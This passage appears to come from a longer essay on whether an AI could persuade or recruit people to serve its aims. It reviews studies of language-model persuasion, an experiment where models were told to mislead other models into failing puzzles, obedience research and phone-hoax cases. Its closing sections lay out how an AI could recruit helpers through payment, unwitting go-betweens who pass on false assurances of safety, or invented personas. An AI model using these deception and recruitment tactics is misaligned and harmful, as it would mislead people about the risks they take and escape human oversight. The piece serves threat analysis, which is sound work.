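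An argument can easily switch from one meaning to the other. For example, someone might argue that AI systems are getting more intelligent because their scores on mathematics tests keep rising, and that more intelligent beings are better at getting others to do what they want, so AI will soon be very good at it. The first step uses the narrow meaning, but the second is convincing only with the broad one. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, made a similar complaint in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He said that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, fluency in language or making correct predictions, depending on the context.

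It seems natural to assume that a more intelligent AI would be more persuasive, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In humans, this may be partly because health and schooling affect many abilities at once. The pattern may be weaker in AI, since engineers can train a model hard on one skill and neglect another. But language models learn most of what they know from the same huge collection of text, which contains both proofs and sales pitches.

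### Persuasion as a search

There is good reason to expect some link between intelligence and persuasiveness. A speaker who can predict how a listener would respond to any message can think of many messages and send the one he expects to work best. A more intelligent speaker should be able to consider more messages and make better predictions.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studied how difficult this search can be. In his model, the speaker has a list of true facts and wants the listener to think a claim at least *p* likely. He can tell her any selection of the facts, and she updates by Bayes's rule. The selection works if

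P(claim and all the selected facts) / P(all the selected facts) ≥ *p*

Checking whether a given selection works is quick, but finding one that works may take very long, because each extra fact doubles the number of selections. A computer that tried a billion selections a second would need about 36 years to try them all for 60 facts, and about 37,000 years for 70.

Testing the facts one at a time doesn't solve this, because facts can change one another's meaning. Suppose the speaker wants a courier to believe that a parcel is harmless. Hearing only that it is ticking would alarm her, and hearing only that the sender repairs clocks would hardly matter. Hearing both would suggest to her that the parcel contains a clock. A speaker who dropped every fact that sounded bad by itself would miss this combination.

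Wojtowicz concluded that the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. He thinks this helps explain why people can be persuaded even when they have access to the same facts as the speaker. They might never find the convincing combination of facts themselves, but they can easily follow it once somebody shows them. It is harder to check whether the facts the speaker left out would change the conclusion.

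Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found a mistake in this proof, which used a listener who demands complete certainty. Choosing what to tell such a listener is easy, because a true fact can only rule possibilities out. The speaker should state every fact he has, and if she still isn't certain, no selection of those facts would make her certain.

Grastien then proved that the problem is hard in general. In his proof, each fact rules out some possibilities in which the claim is false, but also some in which it is true. The speaker therefore has to choose facts that together rule out every possibility in which the claim is false, with no two facts ruling out the same one. This is like choosing from a pile of odd-shaped tiles to cover a floor with no gaps or overlaps.

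So thinking helps with persuasion, but in the worst cases even an enormous amount of thinking may not find the best message. Other cases are easy. In Wojtowicz's example, each fact is a measurement and the speaker wants the average to look high, so he can report only the highest ones. We can't tell from the theorem which kind of case recruitment is. The theorem also assumes that the speaker can predict exactly what the listener will believe, and it doesn't cover whether she would act on that belief if it meant going to prison.

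### Whether humans are near the limit

Some people find it absurd that the best human persuaders could be close to the limit of persuasiveness, because an AI could start by imitating them and then add advantages no human has. It could notice every signal the listener gives, draw on far more knowledge and think for as long as it needed between sentences. It could also rehearse the conversation with simulated people using Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to try out many continuations and explore the promising ones further.

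They also think the burden of proof is on anyone who puts the limit at the highest level seen so far. An ancient Athenian would have been wrong to assume that nothing could be colder than the coldest night in Athens.

This is a good argument that humans are not at the limit of persuasiveness, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. A chess program can rehearse reliably because the rules determine exactly what each move does, whereas a simulated listener is only a guess at how a real one would respond. A search over messages will tend to pick ones whose effect the simulation overestimates.

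Searching through more messages also brings diminishing returns. If the effects of possible messages follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million will be 4.9 better. Searching about 80,000 times as many messages only triples the gain. If the speaker's predictions of the messages' effects have a correlation of only 0.3 with the real effects, both gains shrink to 30% of their size.

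Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried a simple version of this search. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 to that of leading companies' models, possibly because those models' replies were too alike. The method looked only one reply ahead, so a deeper search might achieve more.

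One sceptical argument is that persuasion is limited mainly by how little the speaker knows about the listener. An AI asking a stranger for a favour doesn't know the stranger's mood, worries or plans, and more intelligence only lets it consider more possibilities. On this view, a speaker of human intelligence might succeed 10% of the time and an infinitely intelligent one 20%. These numbers are made up, but they show why it matters how many people have to agree. If a plan needs five particular people, doubling each one's chance of agreeing raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000, so the plan is still very unlikely to work. But an AI that can use anyone who agrees would get twice as many recruits from the same number of requests.

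A speaker can also ask questions and learn what was hidden, but so far knowing more about the listener has helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions details like age and party. This information made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Months of private conversation would reveal much more, but nobody has tested how much that would help.

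In Cegłowski's best-known example, Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into its carrier. However much Hawking knew about cats, he couldn't have talked an unwilling one into going in. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI would also start without a body. Einstein could have picked his cat up, but that would have taken muscle rather than intelligence. Cegłowski adds that an AI much more intelligent than us might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

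The example shows that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee influence. But cats don't understand arguments, whereas an AI trained on human writing shares a language with the people it would try to persuade. Hawking could also have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier. If one person refused an AI's request, it might likewise find someone more willing.

Another objection is that evolution has already optimised human persuasion. Our ancestors depended on winning allies and partners but hardly needed arithmetic, so humans are plausibly much closer to the limit in persuasion than in arithmetic. But evolution was limited to brains that run on food and fit inside a skull. Cegłowski himself accepts a similar point about minds in general, with the analogy that someone who had never seen a motorcycle might think nothing could go faster than a cheetah.

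### Larger models and better training

Larger models usually solve problems better, so size is a rough measure of intelligence. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages about ten political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. A model ten times larger would add about 2.9 points, and one a hundred times larger about 5.8, so each extra point takes a bigger increase in size than the last. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, among the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with only seven billion weights.

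Much of the larger models' advantage came from reliably writing clear messages that argued for the side they were assigned. After the researchers allowed for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already got full marks on this, so the researchers expected persuasiveness to level off soon. However, they hadn't preregistered this analysis, and the study used single messages of about 200 words, so the models couldn't respond to readers' reactions.

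*The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested conversations instead, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

| Change | Added effect on opinions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training with ten times more computation | 1.6 |
| The same, among leading companies' models only | 0.3, not reliably different from zero |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
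| The same, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation, raising an effect from 10 points to 20 through scale alone would take about two million times more computation. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, seems to achieve the same gain with less computation. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was slightly larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

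Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Their method of choosing replies raised the persuasiveness of a model with eight billion weights from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August version of GPT-4o.

Intelligence may still matter despite these results, because post-training can also make a model better at solving problems. The March version of GPT-4o may have been more persuasive partly because it was more capable. The study's newest models date from the first half of 2025, so it can't show whether later progress in mathematics and programming has made models more persuasive.

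The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims. When told to use information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If the false claims were about the risks of an act, the AI would be deceiving people about what they stood to lose. The petition experiments also suggest that an AI that gets better at changing opinions may not get better at persuading people to act.

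### Models that advised one another

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) measured problem-solving and persuasion separately, using Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. Five AI models attempted ten puzzles alone and then with advice from one another. A player could use up to twice as many moves as the shortest solution.

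The researchers gave the advisers the solution, so that a model that was bad at the game could still be a good adviser. They told some advisers to help the player and others to make it fail while sounding helpful. In one version, they also warned the player that the advice might be manipulative. They measured vigilance, meaning how well a player followed good advice and ignored bad advice, on a scale from −1 to 1.

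| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Success at making players fail puzzles they could solve | Vigilance without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 73% | 0.76 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 55% | −0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 61% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 59% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 43% | −0.07 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good at the game. But judging by their vigilance scores, GPT-5 still solved 88% of the puzzles when it got bad advice, while Grok solved only 24%. Even with a warning, Grok solved fewer than half. Gemini's vigilance rose to 0.63 with a warning, so it seems Gemini could resist bad advice but didn't suspect it unprompted.

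Robinson and colleagues found no significant relationship between puzzle-solving and either persuasion or vigilance, and concluded that a model can be good at one of the three without being good at the others. The results in the table are less clear for persuasion. GPT-5 was both the best player and the best at misleading others, and Claude was the worst at both. Across the five models, the correlation between the second and third columns is about 0.76. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 1.

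Claude's low score may partly reflect reluctance, because it sometimes gave helpful advice when told to mislead. Without Claude, the correlation falls to about 0.3. But Claude was also the least persuasive adviser when it was supposed to help, so reluctance probably isn't the whole explanation.

Giving the advisers the solution also removed one way intelligence could aid persuasion, since an adviser who doesn't understand a problem will struggle to give convincing advice about it. The researchers got similar results on the one puzzle they tried without giving advisers the solution.

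The study's biggest limitation is that the models were persuading other models, not people. A model may follow a hint simply because the hint appears in its instructions, and it loses nothing if it gets the puzzle wrong. The study shows that one AI can mislead another, but it is weak evidence about which AI would be best at persuading a human.

Later tests with six newer models replaced the puzzles with browsing the web, merging code and shopping online. The models succeeded 71% of the time without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice. When asked to rate the outcomes, they rated those that good advice led to clearly higher. So they could tell a good outcome from a bad one but often didn't use this ability when another model advised them.

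In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim also tested persuasion on models rather than people. They had leading models negotiate over money and found a correlation of 0.33 between skill at persuading and skill at resisting persuasion. A series of small requests got more than one large request, much as in gradual commitment. Asking for proof was a better defence than refusing.

### Intelligence and leadership in people

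The closest thing to a large body of evidence in humans is research on leadership, which involves persuasion but also planning, experience and luck. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, lower than researchers had thought. With that correlation, someone more intelligent than 999 people in 1,000 would on average be a better leader than about 80% of people.

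The relationship may also reverse at high levels of intelligence. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) studied 379 middle managers and found that ratings of their leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The result fitted Simonton's theory that leaders do best when they are somewhat more intelligent than their followers, but not so much that followers find them hard to understand.

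An AI might avoid that problem by explaining things more simply. Also, few of the managers had very high IQs, and the ratings measured how others saw the managers, not whether they could get anyone to make a sacrifice.

More importantly, differences among humans are a poor guide to a system whose intelligence is far outside the human range. Intelligence can be a weak predictor of influence among managers even though no chimpanzee is intelligent enough to run a company.

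### What "separate" can mean

When people say that intelligence and persuasiveness are separate, they may mean that a system can have one without the other. A single example is enough to show this, such as a brilliant mathematician who is bad at persuading people.

They may instead mean that more intelligent systems tend to be more persuasive, but with many exceptions. The leadership data supports this kind of weak correlation in people. If it also holds for AI, a much more intelligent system would probably be more persuasive, but its test scores would be a poor guide to how much more.

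None of this evidence establishes the strongest claim, that how well a system persuades is independent of how well it solves problems. The two clearly go together at the low end, where the smallest models in the message experiment could hardly persuade anyone because they couldn't write a coherent argument.

If intelligence and persuasiveness are separable, a superintelligence could be mediocre at recruiting people. Somebody could also build a system that is very persuasive but not especially capable otherwise, and the example of the model with eight billion weights suggests that this might not take much computation.

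## Whether persuading people takes a body

An AI that chose its words better than any human would still not be physically present to say them. The sceptic who sorted persuaders into five levels asks why a mother can get her child to send flowers on Mother's Day when a chatbot can't. This is partly because the child can close the laptop if the chatbot nags, but a mother who got no flowers will be sad the next time they meet.

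Being physically present could help a persuader. People may trust someone they can see, and they find it awkward to refuse someone to their face. A visitor can also keep them company, welcome them into a group, protect them or frighten them. An AI might do some of this through text, voice or video, and could pay people to do some of the rest. How much it would lose by not having a body depends on which of these advantages matter most.

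### Milgram with the experimenter out of the room

In his obedience experiments, Stanley Milgram varied how close participants were to the person asking them to do something terrible. An experimenter told them to give a stranger in the next room increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The stranger was an actor, and the shocks weren't real.

Milgram's participants thought they were badly hurting a stranger, when they were hurting nobody. The deception made the cost seem higher than it was, at least to their consciences, whereas the AI that told a courier he was carrying books made the cost seem lower. Milgram's results therefore bear on whether people will knowingly do something dreadful.

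Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment and found that 44% of the 740 participants went to the maximum shock. They caution that many participants seem to have been sceptical about the set-up, which would have made it easier to continue.

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, giving a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
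| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter in the room, but the participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Experimenter in the room, but two fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter in the room, and somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

When the experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone, obedience fell by 40 percentage points, though with so few participants the true effect could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 points. Milgram also reported that some people told the experimenter by telephone that they were raising the voltage while they kept using the weakest shock. An authority who isn't in the room can't stare at people or check what they are doing, though an AI could do some of this with a camera.

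Still, nearly a quarter of participants continued to the end with nobody watching them. Recorded instructions, which couldn't answer questions or objections, were at least as effective as instructions given by telephone.

After adjusting for other differences between the versions, Haslam and colleagues found that the experimenter's distance cut the odds of full obedience to about a third, while letting participants choose the voltage cut them to about a sixteenth. Firm instructions seem to have mattered more than presence, and an AI can give firm instructions in text. But even participants in the telephone version had first met the experimenter in a laboratory at Yale University, and an AI starting from nothing would have neither a prior meeting nor a university affiliation.

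### Why Milgram's participants went on

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (a different Haslam) and Stephen Reicher offer the main reinterpretation of these results. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific work, and they call this engaged followership. Part of the evidence comes from the four standard replies the experimenter used when participants hesitated, which ranged from a polite request to a statement that the participant had no choice. The polite ones usually worked, but the fourth, the only outright order, always led to a refusal.

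If Haslam and Reicher are right, having a cause the listener respects matters more to a persuader than having a body. Birney, Reicher and colleagues tested the idea online, with no experimenter present, in *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022). In two studies, people completed more of a task modelled on Milgram's when they thought it would advance neuroscience rather than social science. A third study didn't reproduce the effect.

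*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) questions whether participants were willing followers. It notes that they were visibly stressed, which would be surprising if they were, and that obedience was just as high when researchers presented the experiment as a commercial marketing test. The fourth reply may also have failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave at any time.

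The same paper describes a rival explanation, that participants dreaded a confrontation with the experimenter. In versions where stopping meant confronting him directly, an average of 55% went to the maximum, compared with 11% in versions where it didn't. The people who lied over the telephone fit this explanation well, since they evidently wanted to stop but didn't want to say so.

If people obeyed Milgram's experimenter because they dreaded a clash with him, an AI would find it much harder to get obedience, because few people dread being rude to a chatbot. But the versions of Milgram's experiment differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the figures of 55% and 11% how much of the difference came from that dread.

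### Favours in person, by telephone and by email

People are much more likely to agree to a stranger's small request in person than by email. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a personality questionnaire, either face to face or by email. An average of 7.15 out of ten agreed face to face, compared with 0.21 by email. Students in both groups had expected about five to agree.

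That 34-fold difference greatly overstates the advantage of having a body, because people who never open an email are counted as having refused the request, and a request made in person is hard to miss.

The second experiment got around this by including only people who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1. The students also asked them to proofread a document for free. In person, an average of 5.43 out of seven agreed, compared with 2.43 by email. The email figure is rough, because only 44 of the 210 people emailed responded and the researchers drew repeated samples from those 44. But among people who were paying attention, asking in person was only about twice as effective. A chatbot whose users are already talking to it is closer to this second case.

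People also said they trusted the students more in person, and this difference in trust explained the results better than the awkwardness of saying no did. But they answered these questions after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

In a later study by the same two researchers, people asked their friends to proofread half a page. Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, reports that asking in person worked best, but audio and video calls both beat email. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) adds that video had no clear advantage over audio. If so, an AI would gain more from a convincing voice than from adding a face.

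An AI may not even need a voice to persuade people. LSE Business Review's *People are more likely to promise to help you* (2016) describes an experiment in which a research assistant asked students to promise to complete a short online survey within 24 hours.

| How the assistant asked | Students who promised |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 88% |
| By telephone | 85% |
| By live text chat | 78% |
| By email, in the laboratory | 67% |
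| By email, at home | 53% |

Text chat came much closer to an in-person conversation than to an email sent to someone's home. The researchers concluded that the key factor is whether the exchange happens live, perhaps because people asked live answer automatically instead of thinking about the effort involved. Chatbots already reply at once, so they could have the same advantage.

But the students kept only 51% of the promises they made by telephone and 36% of those they made by chat. As a result, about 43% of those asked by telephone did the survey, compared with 28% of those asked by chat. The differences in promise-keeping weren't statistically significant, but the rates were low enough that agreeing to a request shouldn't be counted as carrying it out.

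Video also adds little when the aim is to change opinions. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared political videos with written versions of the same content. People were more likely to believe the events had really happened when they watched the videos, but the videos were only slightly more persuasive than the text. The speakers in all these studies were human, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much voice and video would help an AI persuade people.

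### Robots in the room

Experiments with robots can separate the effect of having a body from the effect of being human. In one experiment, people moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. But when it asked them to throw books away, an odd request, they were more likely to do so if it was in the room. They also gave it more personal space there. Making it clearer what the robot on the screen was pointing at didn't eliminate the difference.

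*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed many comparisons of this kind, between robots in the room, robots on screens and characters that existed only on a screen. The book experiment suggests that presence matters more when a request is strange, which would make it harder for an AI without a body to get people to do strange things. But the participants could reasonably assume that the researchers didn't mind losing the books, so they sacrificed almost nothing by throwing them away.

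Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, tested a more serious request. They ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment in which either a professor or a humanoid robot told participants to press ten switches, the last of which supposedly gave a 150-volt shock. In each group, 18 of the 20 participants pressed all ten. Science in Poland reports that the four who refused did so between the seventh and ninth switches.

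Equal results from 20 people per group are consistent with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction, so they don't show that the robot was as effective as the professor. The experiment also stopped at 150 volts, which leaves little room for a difference because most people will go that far for almost any experimenter. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience*, 36 of 40 people did so for a human in the standard role.

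The experiment suggests that the body giving the orders needn't be human. It is weaker evidence on whether a body is needed at all, because it didn't test the same orders given through a loudspeaker. Participants also knew that a university had put the robot there, so they may have been obeying the university.

When the work was dull instead of cruel, people obeyed a robot somewhat less than a human. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) compared human and robot supervisors in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*. Their university, SWPS, reports obedience rates of 75% for the human and 63% for the robot. People also worked more slowly for the robot. A gap of that size probably wouldn't stop an AI from getting people to work for it.

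Looking human doesn't reliably help a robot persuade people. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one study in which people complied more with a robot security guard that seemed more human to them, but four in which making a robot more human-like had no significant effect. It also calls the evidence on giving robots authority mixed. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a 32-person experiment in which participants were more likely to trust a robot for help when researchers presented it as a human's assistant than as the one in charge. An AI might therefore be more persuasive if it claimed to speak for a person.

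### When a voice on the telephone was enough

From the early 1990s until 2004, a man called restaurants and shops across the United States, claimed to be a police officer, and told managers that an employee was suspected of theft. In more than 70 cases, he got someone to detain and strip-search the employee, and sometimes to do worse. In the best-known case, at a Kentucky restaurant in 2004, the call lasted over three hours. The assistant manager lost her job and received probation, and another man who had followed the caller's orders went to prison for five years. A jury later acquitted the man accused of making the call.

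The caller persuaded his victims without being physically present. He never showed a badge and couldn't have stopped anyone from hanging up. He relied on claiming an authority people were used to obeying and on staying on the line, so that anyone who had doubts had to raise them with him.

These people thought they were helping the police, and presumably didn't expect to lose their jobs or go to prison. But they could see how distressed the employee was. The calls combined deception about the legal risk with pressure to override conscience, and they show that a voice can be enough for both.

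These cases don't show how often a phone call is enough, because nobody knows how many managers hung up. Those who did would rarely have made the news. The Kentucky call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part, which fits Milgram's finding that very few people continued once others had refused.

Two hospital experiments support the same conclusion. In 1966, an unknown man telephoned 22 nurses, said he was a doctor, and told each to give a patient an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one would have given it if the researchers hadn't stopped them. But when Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only two out of 18 were ready to give it.

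Persuasion by voice works best on someone who is alone, used to taking orders and unsure what is normal. An AI can call many such people at once and imitate almost any voice. It would have more trouble in a workplace where people call back on a known number or ask the person at the next desk.

### Whether it matters that people know

The fake officer and the fake doctor both relied on people believing they were human, and an AI that admitted what it was might do much worse. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a voice chatbot or a human. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Saying at the start that it was a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%.

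Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot became curt and ended the call sooner. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and less caring, although it was following the same script. The experiment predates ChatGPT, however, and the effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now, so the effect would probably be smaller than 80% today.

Labeling messages as AI-written does much less to protect people's opinions. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this, although nearly everyone believed them. Disclosure made no difference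 in the die-rolling experiments either.

The results may differ because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a buyer has to trust the seller to keep a promise. Someone deciding whether to risk prison for an AI would rely heavily on its promises. If that explanation is right, disclosure should matter most for the risks and sacrifices that nobody has tested.

Some people would also be more willing to help an AI than a human. Users who believed their chatbot was conscious and in danger, as Gavalas allegedly did, had a reason to rescue it that they would not have had with a call-centre worker.

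### Company, status, protection and threats

People do much of what they do for one another in exchange for something, such as a job from an employer or an evening out with a friend. The sceptic with the five levels suspects that exchange accounts for most human persuasion. If so, skill with words would make up for little of what an AI lacks.

Money is often enough to get people to do things, and an AI can send money without a body. It can also keep people company, and many people already spend hours a day talking to chatbots. Giving a chatbot a voice doesn't clearly strengthen people's bond with it. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a voice chatbot were at first less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users.

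Status is harder to give remotely, because it depends on what other people think. Asahara could honour Nakagawa by choosing him for a murder only because their community treated being chosen as an honour. A chatbot that tells a user he is special can't make his neighbours agree. To give him status, it would first need a group of followers who knew one another, and by then it would have solved most of its recruitment problem.

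An AI could pay for a helper's lawyer or warn him that the police were coming, but it couldn't physically protect him from somebody with a knife. An AI that ran a company or a government department well would be in a much stronger position, because it could offer promotions and real protection.

Threats can work at a distance. Criminals regularly extort money from people in other countries, whom they never meet, by threatening to publish intimate photographs. But this works only on people with a secret, and victims usually find it easier to pay than they would to commit a crime. A threat of violence also has to come from someone who seems able to carry it out.

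### Working through a human recruiter

Defenders of the persuasion scenario reply that an AI could get a charismatic person to do the talking. He could meet people in person, and he would have friends who already trusted him. But the AI would first have to recruit him without either of those advantages.

How serious the objection is depends on what the person hired to do the persuading has to know. Persuading people face to face is an ordinary job. An AI that wanted support for a lawful-looking cause could hire professional canvassers without having to persuade them of anything. The canvassers would provide the trust and the awkwardness of refusing that come with meeting in person, so the AI would need money instead of a body.

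A recruiter for an openly criminal project is in a different position, because asking others to commit a serious crime is usually a crime itself. He takes much the same risk as the people he recruits, and the AI has to persuade him by text or telephone to take it, so the objection holds for him. But the AI can choose its recruiter from everyone it talks to, whereas the final helper may have to work in a particular place.

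The human go-between might also recruit very few people. Suppose each recruit brings in *r* others on average. If *r* is less than 1, each person the AI recruits itself leads to 1/(1 − *r*) recruits, counting that person. With *r* at 0.2, go-betweens add only one recruit for every four the AI wins over itself. With *r* at 0.9, each person the AI wins over leads to ten recruits in total. The group keeps growing only if *r* is at least 1. Most violent movements stay small, which suggests that their members rarely recruit at that rate for long.

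A recruiter who doesn't know the truth avoids some of these difficulties. If the AI has convinced him that a parcel is safe, he will sincerely tell his friends so, and even a friend who is good at spotting liars will see nothing wrong. His physical presence would then help deceive them about the risk, and nobody, including him, would have knowingly accepted it.

The AI may not need a real person. The man who telephoned the restaurants posed as an invented police officer, and in the Kentucky case he also claimed to have the assistant manager's boss on another line. An invented person doesn't have to be paid and can't confess, but the deception fails as soon as somebody insists on meeting him.
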